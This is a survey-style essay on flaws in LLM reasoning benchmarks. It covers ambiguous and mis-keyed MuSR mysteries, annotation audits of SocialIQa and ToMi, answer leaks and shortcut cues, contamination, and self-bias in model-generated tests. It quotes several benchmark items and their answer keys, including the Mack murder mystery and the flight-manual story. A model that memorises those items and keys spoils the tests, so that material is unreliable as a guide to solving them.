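Palta and colleagues took 250 commonsense questions, half from Social IQa and half from CommonsenseQA, and had five people rate each answer choice on its own, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). In 22.4% of the questions, the choice with the highest average rating was not the recorded answer. When the researchers inspected these questions by hand, the most common problems were ambiguity and a mismatch in meaning between the question and its choices. They also inspected an equal number of the other questions and found no prominent problem in most of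 them.

One of the 22.4% asks how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and redeeming themselves. "Proud" averaged 4.8, "relieved" 4.2 and "accomplished" 3.6, and the recorded answer is not "proud". The ratings for "relieved" were 5, 2, 5, 5 and 4, so it would have tied with "proud" if the person who gave it a 2 had given it a 5. The question is close, and the ratings don't establish that "proud" is the right answer. When other people saw all the choices together, their majority vote matched the recorded answer in over 87% of the 250 questions, so 22.4% overestimates the share of recorded answers that are wrong.

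### The murder at the bungee site

The nunchaku case, the first mystery that Sprague and colleagues print, has an apparent contradiction but is not ambiguous. The victim is Mack, and the innocent suspect, Ana, is one of his housemates.

| | Mackenzie | Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Bought nunchaku a week earlier and trains with them; the detective finds a pair that matches the forensics report | None |
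| Motive | Lost the team captaincy to Mack and was jealous of him | Mack mocked her faith and pressed her to jump |
| Opportunity | Admits that he was at the site | Signed up to jump and left home in Mack's company |

The records show no one else at the site that day, yet Mackenzie admits that he was there. The conflict arose because GPT-4 built the evidence in a separate tree for each suspect. The line about the records comes from Ana's tree, where it helps show that she and Mack were alone together, while Mackenzie's admission comes from his own. The sample prompt for this step includes only one suspect's tree, so GPT-4 would have had no way to detect the conflict.

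Mackenzie's tree also includes witnesses who saw him at the site during the murder. The finished story is vaguer and has witnesses around the park repeatedly pointing at the bungee scaffolding, so the main evidence that he was there is his own admission.

A reader can reconcile the two statements by assuming that the records are incomplete. Mackenzie then has all three incriminating facts and Ana has two. If the records are complete, they exclude Ana as well as Mackenzie, because the story mentions only Mack in them. In that case, Mackenzie has two incriminating facts and Ana has one.

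A reader could doubt the key only by taking the records to mean that Mack and Ana were there alone, as GPT-4 intended in Ana's tree, and dismissing Mackenzie's admission. Each suspect would then seem to have two facts. But the question defines opportunity as access to the crime scene, and witnesses had seen Mackenzie arguing with Mack there before, so he still has opportunity on this reading. Nothing in the story connects Ana with nunchaku, so the key is still correct.

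One more fact would change that. Suppose a pair of nunchaku hung in the hallway of the house Ana shares with Mack. She would then have access to the type of weapon that killed him, and both suspects would meet all three criteria. One reader could still accuse Mackenzie because of the forensics report, while another could accuse Ana because she travelled with the victim and cleans her car after every use, which would now look like an attempt to remove evidence.

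Sprague and colleagues' method of making a partner for each mystery comes close to producing ambiguous items. Turning Ana into the murderer takes two new trees, one that gives her a means and one that replaces one of Mackenzie's three incriminating facts with a harmless one. With only the first change, the item would be ambiguous because both Ana and Mackenzie could be the murderer.

### What an educated guess concedes

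The question about Mack's murder includes the strict rule that only the murderer meets all three criteria. It also includes an instruction for cases where both suspects seem to qualify or neither does, which is to make an "educated guess" and choose the suspect for whom the criteria are best established.

This instruction is sensible, because a model has to give some answer, but it changes the task from checking whether each fact is present, as under the strict rule, to judging how strong the evidence is. The program Φ can't compute that strength, because the gold facts have no weights. GPT-4 also wasn't told to make the murderer's case stronger when it wrote the evidence for each suspect. When a story leads a careful reader to the fallback, the recorded answer is still the suspect whom the program made guilty, but the program gives no reason to expect that suspect to have the stronger case.

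The prompt's wording also limits what agreement among human solvers can prove, because Sprague and colleagues gave their human solvers the same prompt as the models. A solver who thinks both suspects qualify and guesses the recorded one is counted as correct, even though they found the item ambiguous. A developer could detect this by asking solvers to report whether they guessed because both suspects seemed to qualify.

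### When a busy person counts as having seen a move

The object stories have a similar ambiguity. According to the prompt, a person observes a move only if they can see the new location and are not "too distracted" by what they are doing. Neither the prompt nor the program specifies how much distraction is too much.

In one published story, the pilot, Richard, carries a flight manual from the cockpit to his office while Lisa, a flight attendant, is teaching a new recruit to serve drinks. The copilot, Tom, later returns it to the cockpit while Lisa is chatting with a passenger some distance away. The question is where Lisa would look for the manual. In GPT-4's tree, she misses both moves, so the recorded answer is the cockpit. But the first miss rests only on the commonsense fact that people who concentrate on a task are "often unaware" of what happens around them. A reader who thinks Lisa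 would notice the pilot leaving with the manual, but not its return, should answer "office".

That reading is weak, because in the story Richard is only "clutching something", and a flight manual belongs in the cockpit anyway. The answer is less clear in other stories. In the recording-studio story, Danny moves a notebook from the piano to the producer's desk while its owner, Ricky, plays the guitar. The reasoning tree includes the fact that Ricky's eyes are closed, so he couldn't have seen the move. GPT-4 left this out of the story and wrote only that he was absorbed in his playing. The published question is about Danny, but if it had asked where Ricky would look for his notebook, readers would have had to judge whether he was too absorbed to notice the move, and they could have defended either the piano or the desk.

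### Solvable but not obvious

MuSR's mysteries need a balance that writers of detective fiction have long called fair play, in which the clues give the reader a real chance to identify the culprit without making the answer obvious. Wagner, Keydar and Abend (2026) formalize this idea in *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative*. They treat a reader as a function M that takes the first i paragraphs of a story and returns a probability for each suspect. A gullible reader follows surface clues and falls for misdirection, while a brilliant reader draws the best possible inference from all the clues.

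Their main theorem relates three quantities, which they measure in units of information. For any reader M at any point i in the story,

misdirection + clue information ≤ intelligence gap

Misdirection is how much worse off M is than someone with no idea who did it. Clue information is how much the brilliant reader has learned from the clues so far, and the intelligence gap is how much more the brilliant reader has learned from them than M has. A story with informative clues can therefore mislead only people who read them poorly. A benchmark needs this property because it is meant to separate good reasoners from bad ones.

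The two readers also give a neat way to tell ambiguity from difficulty. Consider the probability that each of them assigns to the recorded murderer at the end of a two-suspect mystery:

| Item | Gullible reader | Brilliant reader |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | High | High |
| Difficult but fair | Low | High |
| Ambiguous | Any | Near 50% |
| Wrong key | Any | Low |

Wagner and colleagues' test of solvability is too lenient for checking an answer key, because an ambiguous mystery could easily pass it. They calculate the share of paragraphs at which a reader's leading suspect is the true culprit. A story passes if the best-informed reader beats random guessing by at least 1/L, where L is the number of paragraphs. In a story of 30 paragraphs, that margin is about three percentage points. The measure also counts only the leading suspect, so a reader who is 51% sure of the culprit scores the same as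 one who is 99% sure.

Even so, many machine-written stories failed to give careful readers an adequate advantage over gullible ones, including four of ten by GPT-4o and six of ten by Llama 3.3 70B. Wagner and colleagues simulated both kinds of reader with language models and also tested people. People beat the simulated gullible reader by 32.5 percentage points on Agatha Christie's Poirot stories, but by only 6.7 on Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories. On one Holmes story, people did worse than the simulated one, possibly because they expected a twist and discounted the obvious suspect. Sprague and colleagues rule out that kind of reasoning by stating the three criteria in the question.

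### An audit of three social reasoning tests

No published audit gives a rate of ambiguity for MuSR, but *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?* (Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues, 2025) examined three older tests of similar skills: SocialIQa (which Palta and colleagues also sampled), ToMi and FauxPas-EAI. ToMi uses templates to generate stories about people who move objects, and FauxPas-EAI has 44 stories, half of which contain a social blunder. Two researchers reviewed every item, supervised by a senior colleague. The team also ran five models, from GPT-3 to OpenAI's o1, and used their odd answers to find possible flaws. The figures here come from the 2025 preprint; the conference version followed in March 2026.

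| Test | Structural flaws | Semantic flaws | Pragmatic flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQa (1,954 questions) | 85 (4.4%) | 361 (18.5%) | 130 (6.7%) |
| ToMi (600 questions) | 50 (8.3%) | 126 (21.0%) | 270 (45.0%) |

In SocialIQa, the structural flaws include duplicates and broken sentences, and the pragmatic ones include answers that no real person would give. The semantic flaws include vague questions with several equally plausible answers, but also questions that attribute an action to the wrong person. The 18.5% therefore includes flaws other than ambiguity.

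ToMi's flaws are different. Its templates leave little to common sense, but the 50 structural flaws are wrong recorded answers, and most of the rest are errors in labelling the type of story or the characters' roles. The closest it comes to ambiguity is in the scoring. In about 30% of the responses that the standard scoring marked wrong, the model named the room and the key named the container in that room. Both answers are true, and the question doesn't make clear which one is expected. MuSR avoids this by listing the choices.

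Mousavi and colleagues found problems in only four of the FauxPas-EAI stories. One type of faulty question depends on whether a teacher knows a student's parent, which the reader can only guess. The flawed stories came from all three of the benchmark's sources: a clinical test, people who later added stories, and a language model.

After the researchers removed the 576 flawed SocialIQa questions, GPT-4's score rose from 81% to 90% and o1's from 80% to 92%, putting o1 ahead. Both leads are small enough that they could be due to chance. But these scores imply that GPT-4 matched the answer key on about 60% of the removed questions and o1 on about 51%, so GPT-4's original one-point lead came entirely from questions that the reviewers considered faulty. Part of the rise in scores may be circular if the reviewers knew which questions the models had missed and looked harder for faults in those.

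### Four remedies

A developer can prevent some ambiguity by requiring a margin between the best answer and the runner-up, as Sprague and colleagues do with the scores in team allocation. Palta and colleagues found that people agreed less about the best choice when the two most plausible choices had similar ratings, which supports requiring a margin. In the mysteries, the program could widen the margin from one fact to two by giving the innocent suspect one incriminating fact instead of two, though the mystery would be easier. In the object stories, the program would need to give a physical cause, such as a wall or a closed door, for every move that a character misses.

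A margin in the gold facts doesn't guarantee a margin in the story. To measure the story's margin, a developer would need ratings from readers, which are expensive. Palta and colleagues never had the same person rate two choices for one question. Under that rule, collecting five ratings for each suspect would require ten readers per mystery, or 2,500 readings in total, of stories about 900 words long.

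The most common remedy for existing items is deletion. *Reasoning for Social Audio-Visual Question Answering* (2026) describes a clean-up of IntentBench, a test that reuses questions about videos from an older set. The researchers ranked the questions by how suspicious they looked, using an audit by Claude Haiku 4.5 and the share of several models that answered correctly. They then checked all 2,356 by hand and removed 192 (8.1%). Some were ambiguous because IntentBench had reused correct answers to other questions as wrong options, and these were also true of the video.

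Deleting every item on which readers disagree is simple, but it also removes hard items that some readers merely got wrong. This can change what the test measures, because the remaining items favour inferences that everyone finds obvious. MuSR's developers could at least generate replacements for deleted items.

Accepting several answers keeps the item but makes guessing easier. If two of three choices count as correct, random guessing succeeds 67% of the time instead of 33%. If a mystery has only two suspects and both are accepted, every answer is correct and the item can't test the model's reasoning.

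A "contested" label avoids both problems. The developer keeps the item and its recorded answer, marks it as contested, and reports scores with and without such items. If two models swap ranks between the two scores, as GPT-4 and o1 did on SocialIQa, readers can see that the ranking depends on disputed answers. The label also lets later researchers overrule a bad decision, which is harder once an item has been removed. Of the four remedies, this seems the best for MuSR items already in use, with a wider margin for new ones.

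### Disagreement as data

Some disagreement is worth keeping because it reflects how people read. Palta and colleagues point out that common sense is often a matter of degree and varies between cultures, and that all their annotators were in the United States. A single answer key makes one group's assumptions the standard for everyone. If 70% of careful readers choose one answer and 30% another, a model that assigns those probabilities has learned how people's answers divide, and a benchmark could reward that.

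Scoring against a single recorded answer can't reward a model for reproducing disagreement among readers. If a model gives the recorded answer with probability q, its expected score on the item is q, however many readers disagree with that answer. Suppose 70% of readers choose the recorded answer and 30% choose another. A model that reproduces this split has an expected score of 0.7, while a model that always gives the recorded answer scores 1.

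To use the disagreement, a developer would have to compare the model's probabilities with the readers' votes, which takes many more readers. If ten votes split seven to three, the true share for the leading answer could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. Some votes would also be mistakes. Sprague and colleagues attribute many of their human solvers' errors to inattention. To tell careless votes from thoughtful objections, a developer has to ask the readers in the minority for their reasons.

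## Whether the text gives the answer away

A leak is any feature of an item that makes it possible to find the answer without doing the reasoning the item is meant to test. An item can leak even if its answer key is correct and only one answer is defensible, so checking the key won't find leaks.

Whether a clue is a leak depends on what the item is meant to test. A recording of a suspect buying the murder weapon points to the murderer, but it isn't a leak, because the model is supposed to weigh such evidence. Chapter length would be a leak if the murderer's chapter were always the longer one, because a model could then score 100% by counting words.

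There are four main kinds of leak, and they need different tests.

| Kind of leak | Example | Tests that can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated conclusion | The story says that a character couldn't see a move | Keyword search, including paraphrases |
| Surface cue | Wrong answers are longer than right ones | Answering from the choices alone, or with the story removed; a classifier trained on surface features |
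| Trace of the generation rule | Only innocent suspects have an irrelevant odd habit | Simple rule baselines; cutting the decisive evidence from the story |
| Contamination | The item was in the model's training data | Freshly generated items |

### Conclusions in other words

A MuSR story leaks a gold fact if it states the fact instead of making the reader infer it. Sprague and colleagues try to prevent this with keyword validators, which reject words such as "motive" in the lower levels of the reasoning tree.

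But GPT-4 can express a conclusion without using any of the forbidden words. In the flight story, one gold fact is that Richard, the pilot, did not see his copilot Tom return the manual to the cockpit. As evidence, GPT-4 wrote that Tom moved while Richard was "not in a position to observe him". This merely restates the conclusion, but it passes the validator, which checks only for the names of key objects and places. The finished story describes Tom's path as "charted away from the watchful gaze of Richard", although the prompt prohibited any indication of whether someone sees something. The published question is about Lisa, so the leak does not give away its answer, but a question about Richard would require much less inference.

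The nunchaku mystery has a similar problem. The word "motive" never appears in the story, but the detective attributes Mackenzie's remarks about the victim to "a potent brew of jealousy", which the reader was supposed to infer.

The validator can miss even literal matches. In the casino mystery, one step in the argument that Harry had the opportunity relies on a commonsense fact containing the words "motive" and "means". The validator, as Sprague and colleagues describe it, should have rejected both words. The same step mentions Harry's debt, which suggests a motive without using the word.

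### Answers in the instructions

Answers can also leak through the text around a problem. *Self-Reflective APIs* (Canedo and Chethan, 2026) describes a case from a test of whether machine-readable fixes help AI agents recover from errors. The agents submitted recipes to a program that enforced unusual rules, such as a ban on coconut milk in French dishes. When the program rejected a recipe, it returned a generic error, a plain-English diagnosis, or the diagnosis plus a machine-readable fix.

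In an early version, agents did about as well with the diagnosis alone as with the fix. The diagnoses already contained the fixes, including details such as the brand of flour. Canedo and Chethan removed the fixes from the diagnoses, but the gap in performance still didn't widen as expected. The test script was also copying each task's success criteria into the prompt, including notes such as "Agent should replace coconut milk with regular milk or cream".

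After removing both leaks, the researchers ran ten tasks three times for each model and type of response. The table shows the percentage of the 30 attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Generic error | Diagnosis | Diagnosis and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.0 | 60.0 | 96.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.7 | 46.7 | 86.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.0 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

The fix clearly helped the two Claude models, but the 13-point gain for GPT-4o mini could be due to chance (p = 0.435). Canedo and Chethan give no scores for these tasks from before the audit, so the size of the leaks' effect is unknown. They found the second leak because the result was still not what they expected. This calls for some caution, since a researcher who had got the expected result at once might never have looked.

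Canedo and Chethan's remedy is a script that developers can run before each evaluation. It collects the known fixes from the program's source code, adds a hand-written list of paraphrases and other giveaways, and searches every field the model can read for all of these. This is better than searching for a few forbidden words, but it misses any paraphrase that isn't on the list.

### Right answers without the question

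In a multiple-choice test, the wording of the choices can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. An easy way to check is to hide the question and see how often models still choose correctly. Chizhov and colleagues did this with HellaSwag, which takes its correct endings from existing texts and its wrong endings from an early GPT model. When they removed the passage before the ending, about 68% of predictions stayed the same on average. All ten models they compared answered the same 18% of the questions correctly without the passage.

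They also ran Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on HellaSwag and three other benchmarks. The figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Chance | With the question | Without the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25 | 79.2 | 64.6 |
| PIQA | 50 | 86.4 | 77.1 |
| Global PIQA (English) | 50 | 84.6 | 79.7 |
| Winogrande | 50 | 58.9 | 49.8 |

Accuracy falls to chance only on Winogrande, probably because its choices are single words, which leave little room for giveaways. HellaSwag's wrong endings are often absurd on their own, such as one about improving the colour of a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl" seats. Length also matters. Llama 3.2 1B scored 72% when the correct ending was the longest and 59% when it wasn't.

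Contamination could also explain how a model answers correctly without the question, since it may have memorised the answers. Chizhov and colleagues argue that this isn't the main cause, because many of the unchanged predictions were wrong, and memorising the key wouldn't produce wrong answers. Their argument is convincing for the wrong predictions, but some of the right ones could still come from memory. The researchers accept that they can't rule this out for models whose training data is secret.

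Hiding the question can show that the choices leak without showing which cue is responsible. A classifier that sees only a few named features is more informative. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, built one for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The version they used has 790 questions, each with one true and one false answer. Their classifier uses six features of an answer:

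- the number of negations
- whether it opens with a negation
- the rate of hedging words
- its length in words
- the average length of its words
- the variety of its vocabulary

They trained the classifier on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest, rotating until they had tested every pair. It classified 68.9% of the answers correctly without seeing any questions. Without the negation count, its accuracy fell to 62.5%. Some link between negation and truth is hard to avoid in a test about misconceptions, where the true answer is often some form of "no". But a model could still gain points by habitually preferring negative answers.

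Namjoo and colleagues applied the same six features to 13 other benchmarks. They compared the benchmarks by AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 by chance. TruthfulQA scored 0.715. HaluEval QA was the worst, at 0.973. Its wrong answers, which a language model wrote, average 11.2 words, while its right answers average 2.3. MedHallu, a medical test that also has model-written wrong answers, scored 0.821. HaluBench has the same problem as HaluEval QA because 10,000 of its 14,900 items are copied from there, and the AUC on those items is 0.971.

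HellaSwag, HaluEval QA and MedHallu, the original sets with model-written wrong answers, take their correct answers from elsewhere, so any difference in style between the two sources reveals which answer is correct. MuSR mostly avoids this problem, because GPT-4 writes about every suspect and the choices are names or places. Its object stories could still fail a test with the story removed, because a model asked where someone would look for a flight manual could correctly pick "cockpit" from the choices without reading the story.

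To repair TruthfulQA, Namjoo and colleagues repeatedly removed the pair that most reinforced the classifier's cues, then retrained it. They stopped when the AUC fell to 0.53 and restored any pairs that didn't raise it again. This left 476 pairs, on which the classifier's accuracy was 52.2%. That low accuracy is partly guaranteed, because they chose the pairs to make this classifier fail. The ranking of 14 models stayed close to the original, with a rank correlation of 0.915, which is within the range for random subsets of the same size.

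Other cues can remain. PIQA had an AUC of only 0.509 on the six features, yet Gemma scored 77.1% on it without seeing the questions. Perhaps one choice is often physically absurd, which counting words or negations would not detect.

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) shows that tests that hide part of an item can also miss patterns that give the answer away. Suppose the murderer's name always began with the same letter as the victim's. A model that saw only the suspects' names would score at chance, but a model that also saw the victim's name could solve every mystery. Feng and colleagues found such patterns in SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. A model that saw only the second sentence, plus some trivial patterns from the first, solved 15% of the examples that researchers had considered hard.

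Success with only part of an item can also be misleading. *MuSeToM* (2026) is a story benchmark about how sensory cues change a character's beliefs. A classifier that read only the cues reached 67.8% balanced accuracy, where chance is 50%. But some cues are meant to be stronger evidence than others, so the classifier may have picked up their intended meaning rather than an accident of wording. Without the story and the character's initial belief, the model Kimi-K2-Thinking scored 20 points lower on one task and 38 points lower on another, so it was not relying on the cues alone.

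### Two simple rules for MuSR

A simple rule baseline answers questions mechanically, without the intended reasoning. Sprague and colleagues tried one on the mysteries and another on the object stories, and concluded that both performed near chance.

For the mysteries, the rule was to accuse the suspect with the longest chapter. It scored 50.0%, exactly chance. The result shows no sign of a length bias, but a test on 250 items could have missed a bias of up to about six points.

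For the object stories, the rule was to choose the location that the story mentions most. It scored 35.9%, compared with 24.6% for guessing, and that is not near chance:

standard error = √(0.246 × 0.754 / 256) = 2.7 points

(35.9 − 24.6) / 2.7 = 4.2 standard errors

Random guessing would do this well less than once in 10,000 attempts. The rule of counting place names also beat four of the seven models that Sprague and colleagues tested: Llama 2 7B (29.3%) and three sizes of Vicuna, another open model (29.7%, 34.4% and 31.2%).

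This calculation treats the items as independent, but MuSR's method allows several questions about one story. If every story had four questions and the rule always got all four right or all four wrong, the standard error would double and the gap would shrink to 2.1 standard errors. That is an extreme case, because questions about the same story can have different answers.

Picking the choice that the story mentions most often solves both published object items. "Cockpit" appears three times in the flight story, and "producer's desk" appears three times in the recording-studio story. The rule probably works because a story names a place whenever an object starts or arrives there, so busy places get more mentions and are also more often the answer.

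A better rule might be to track the objects and ignore what anyone saw. This also solves both published items, although they are supposed to test whether a model can follow a character's beliefs. In one, the flight manual ends up back in the cockpit, where Lisa thinks it has been all along, and in the other, Danny happens to notice the earphones in their new place.

We can roughly estimate how well this rule would score across the whole set from how the stories are generated. The person who moves an object knows where it went, and each bystander sees the move with probability 0.33. If each question concerns a random person and object, the chance that the person knows about the object's last move is 1/3 + (2/3 × 0.33), or about 55%. The rule would then score at least 55%, not far below GPT-4's 60.9%. If the questions never concern the person who made the last move, it would score about 33%,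 or somewhat more because of coincidences such as the manual's return. Sprague and colleagues don't report this baseline, but they could compute it from the gold facts alone.

The paper reports no rule for team allocation. One possible rule is to ignore teamwork and choose the assignment with the highest total skill. This gives the recorded answer in both published team allocation items.

### The innocent suspect's odd habit

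Sprague and colleagues added suspicious facts to control the length bias, but these facts may give the answer away in another way. Only the innocent suspect gets one, so a reader who spots an odd habit unrelated to the murder can accuse the other suspect without weighing the evidence.

Both published mysteries fit this pattern. In one, Ana keeps her car obsessively clean, but the murderer is Mackenzie. In the other, Rosemary has unexplained mood swings, but the murderer is Harry. A third MuSR mystery seems to fit as well. It appears in *Think or Not?* (2025), a study of how efficiently models reason. A suspect named Letti keeps buying pet-store animals that then disappear, but the recorded murderer is the other suspect, Deborah.

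These examples illustrate a pattern that follows from the design, because the program gives a suspicious fact to every suspect except the murderer. It is still unclear whether a reader can recognise that fact in the finished story and whether models use it. A reader could easily mistake Ana's cleaning for an attempt to destroy evidence, and GPT-4 may invent odd habits for the murderer.

The instructions also hint at the pattern by warning that an innocent suspect "may be suspicious for some other reason". GPT-4 scored 65.6% when told only to think step by step and 80.4% with the full instructions, which also explain means, motive and opportunity. That explanation probably accounts for most of the gain, but Sprague and colleagues didn't test the hint separately.

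Pairing each mystery with a partner that has the other murderer protects against many leaks, but not this one. If Ana is guilty in one story and Mackenzie in the other, a cue that stays with a person, such as a name or a job, predicts the murderer only half the time. But the suspicious fact moves to whichever suspect is innocent, so it still identifies the murderer in both stories.

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019) defines two measures that would be useful here. A cue's applicability, α, is the number of items in which it occurs with one choice but not the other. Its productivity, π, is the share of those items in which it predicts the right answer. In MuSR, the cue would be an odd habit unrelated to the crime, and it would predict that the other suspect is guilty. In the gold facts, α is 250 and π is 100%. To find the values for the stories, readers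 who don't know the answer key would have to mark any such habits in each chapter.

A high π would show that the shortcut exists, but not that models use it. To test that, a developer could cut the evidence for one of the murderer's three incriminating facts, leaving each suspect with two. A model that only weighs the evidence should then choose the recorded murderer about half the time. On 250 items, a score above about 56% would mean that something else in the story gives the answer away. Removing the suspicious fact as well would show how much of the excess over half came from it. A score below about 44% would suggest that the odd habits draw suspicion to the innocent suspect, as intended. One response printed in *Think or Not?* accuses Letti, and this may have been why.

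No published study appears to have run these tests. Indirect evidence suggests that GPT-4 didn't need the shortcut in 2023. Sprague and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge means, motive and opportunity separately for each suspect, then accused whoever had more of them, breaking ties at random. This method makes no direct use of the suspicious facts, yet it scored 77.6%, close to the 80.4% from ordinary prompting. When the prompt included a solved example, both methods scored 86.0%. Newer models might behave differently, especially if they were trained on stories like these.

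The leak is hard to remove without bringing back the length bias. The murderer has one more incriminating fact than the innocent suspect, so if both have the same total number of facts, the innocent suspect must have one more of some other kind. A developer could give each suspect a random number of odd habits, regardless of guilt. A solver then couldn't use the habits to identify the murderer, and the total number of facts would help only a little.

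### What fresh stories can fix

You can't find contamination by reading an item, because the problem is in the model's training data. The usual check is to search that data for strings of words that also occur in the benchmark. Outsiders rarely have the data, and the search misses reworded items. *SHELF* (2026), a synthetic benchmark about library records, cites earlier work in which a model trained on a reworded test set escaped detection. *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity* (2025) notes that synthetic training data can imitate a benchmark's ideas without sharing its wording.

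Finding an item in the training data also does not show how much it raised the score. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found, using a set of mathematics problems called MATH, that further training on fresh data reduced the effect of contamination. Its largest model had only 344 million parameters, so the result may not hold for today's leading models.

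Researchers can use fresh items to test for memorisation without seeing the training data. If a model has memorised the old items, it should do worse on new ones of the same kind. *SHELF* cites GSM1k, a fresh test built to match an older one, and reports that accuracy was up to eight points lower on GSM1k.

MuSR is rather small for this test. For a model that scores about 80% on two sets of 250 mysteries, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 250), or 3.6 points, so a drop of less than about seven points could be due to chance. Reducing that margin to four points would take about 770 mysteries in each set. The new stories might also be harder, particularly if a newer model writes them. A developer could check this with a model whose training ended before MuSR's release, which should score about the same on both sets if they are equally hard.

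Regenerating MuSR, as Sprague and colleagues propose, deals with memorised items, because remembering who killed Mack doesn't help a model with a new story. But if the generation rules stay the same, innocent suspects will still have odd habits and busy places will still be good guesses. A model that learned these patterns from the old stories could use them on the new ones. Its scores on the old and new stories would then match, and comparing them wouldn't reveal that both were too high. *SHELF* makes a similar distinction, noting that fresh records protect against direct overlap but don't remove biases that come from the source.

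To detect learned patterns, a developer has to write new items that break them but keep the task the same. In the mysteries, the developer could give the murderer an odd habit too. In the object stories, the developer could ask only about people who are wrong about where the object is.

Namjoo and colleagues did something like this for TruthfulQA. They had a language model write two new sets of 131 answer pairs, and people verified which answers were true. The model wrote one set naturally and reversed the usual cues in the other, so that the false answers were longer and had the negations and hedges. The researchers then trained truth classifiers on TruthfulQA, using the internal representations of nine existing models. The classifier based on Llama 3.2 3B scored 63.4% on the natural pairs but only 26.7% on the reversed ones, far worse than guessing. The sets also differ in subject, with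 neutral facts in the natural pairs and misconceptions in the reversed ones. But training the same classifier on the cleaned 476 pairs raised its score on the reversed set to 45.0%, with no significant change on the natural set. If the researchers had tested the original classifier only on new, naturally written answers, they would have missed its dependence on style.

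## Whether the test favours the model that wrote it

Self-bias is the extra score a model gets on a benchmark because it wrote the questions or the answer key. It can distort a comparison even when every item looks sound, because the items may be easier for that model than for others of the same ability. Comparing the model's accuracy on its own test with its accuracy on another test won't reveal self-bias, because one test may be easier for every model.

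Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, remove the effect of difficulty by comparing each model with a group of reference models that take the same test:

relative performance = model's accuracy / average accuracy of the reference models

self-bias = relative performance on the model's own test − relative performance on a human-made test

Suppose a model scores 66% on its own test, where the reference models average 60%, so its relative performance there is 1.10. If it scores 50% on a human-made test where the reference models also average 50%, its relative performance is 1.00, and its self-bias is 0.10.

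Yuan and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each write a mathematics test and a language understanding test, then take all the tests. The human-made tests used for comparison were MATH and MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many academic subjects. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. On a test where the reference models average 60%, those figures correspond to about 6 and 3.5 percentage points.

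A statistical check for contamination of the human-made baseline tests gave significant results for two of the seven models on MATH and four on MMLU-Pro. A model that has memorised MATH scores too high on it, which makes its self-bias look smaller than it is and the uncontaminated models' self-bias look larger. Contamination does not affect the average across the seven models, though. They were also the reference group, so their relative performances on any one test must average exactly 1.

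### When a model repeats its own mistakes

Yuan and colleagues trace self-bias to three sources, and measure each by letting the model control only one part of the test.

| Source | What the model supplies | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer keys | Answers to human-written questions | 0.0921 (67%) | 0.0545 (80%) |
| Choice of questions | Questions that someone else rewords and answers | 0.0247 (18%) | 0.0077 (11%) |
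| Style | New wording for human-written questions | 0.0205 (15%) | 0.0061 (9%) |

The percentages are shares of the sum of the three sources, which exceeds the total self-bias by about a third in mathematics and a fifth in language understanding. The sources therefore overlap or partly offset each other, and it would be wrong to attribute 67% of the 0.103 self-bias to wrong answer keys. However, the sources rank in the same order on both tests, and wrong answer keys are by far the largest.

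Ideally, the "someone else" in the second row would have been a person, but Yuan and colleagues considered that impractical across so many settings and used OpenAI's o3-mini instead. The model's own tendencies could have affected that row, particularly for the two generators that also come from OpenAI. The figures for wrong keys don't depend on o3-mini, because they come from human-written questions with human-made answers to compare against.

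Wrong keys matter so much because a model that gets a question wrong when it writes the key will often get it wrong in the same way when it takes the test, and the scoring program then marks it right. Take a question that model A answers correctly 30% of the time, making the same mistake on every other attempt. Model B is better and answers correctly 70% of the time, but when it fails, it makes that mistake too. If A writes the key in one attempt, the chances of matching it are:

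A: 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58%

B: 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%

The weaker model comes out 16 points ahead on a question where it should be 40 points behind.

Yuan and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let pᵢ(y) be the probability that model i gives answer y to a question, and let there be T models. The average rate at which models match their own keys, minus the average rate at which they match a key written by a randomly chosen model, is

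(1 / 2T²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_y [pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y)]²

A sum of squares can't be negative, so on average models score at least as well against their own keys as against other models' keys, and they score strictly better unless they all give the same answers at the same rates. The proof covers only the average, so an individual model can still score higher against another model's key. For example, a model that answers correctly 60% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake matches its own key 52% of the time and a perfect model's key 60% of the time.

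In the equation that splits accuracy between sound and faulty items, this advantage appears in g, the rate at which a model matches the key on faulty items. When the key is wrong, g is low for ordinary models but high for the model that wrote the key.

### Mixing several generators

Yuan and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy. In the first stage, the models improve one another's items. All the generators suggest topics, and each plans its questions from the merged list. A randomly chosen generator rewords each question, and the original generator reconsiders its answer after reading the others' answers and reasoning. The second stage pools the items from all the generators into one test of the same size as before.

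The table shows self-bias and the correlation between models' scores on the generated test and on a human-made one. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores lie on a straight line. These runs used a larger pool of reference models, so self-bias in mathematics starts at 0.121 instead of 0.103.

| Version | Mathematics: bias | Mathematics: correlation | Language: bias | Language: correlation | Common sense: bias | Common sense: correlation |
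|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.121 | 0.786 | 0.080 | 0.682 | 0.110 | 0.648 |
| With improved items | 0.100 | 0.837 | 0.052 | 0.715 | 0.093 | 0.663 |
| Also pooled equally | 0.022 | 0.922 | 0.008 | 0.795 | 0.018 | 0.783 |
| Also weighted | 0.014 | 0.939 | 0.001 | 0.834 | 0.005 | 0.815 |

Yuan and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler way of generating tests. Across both methods and all three subjects, the average correlation rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

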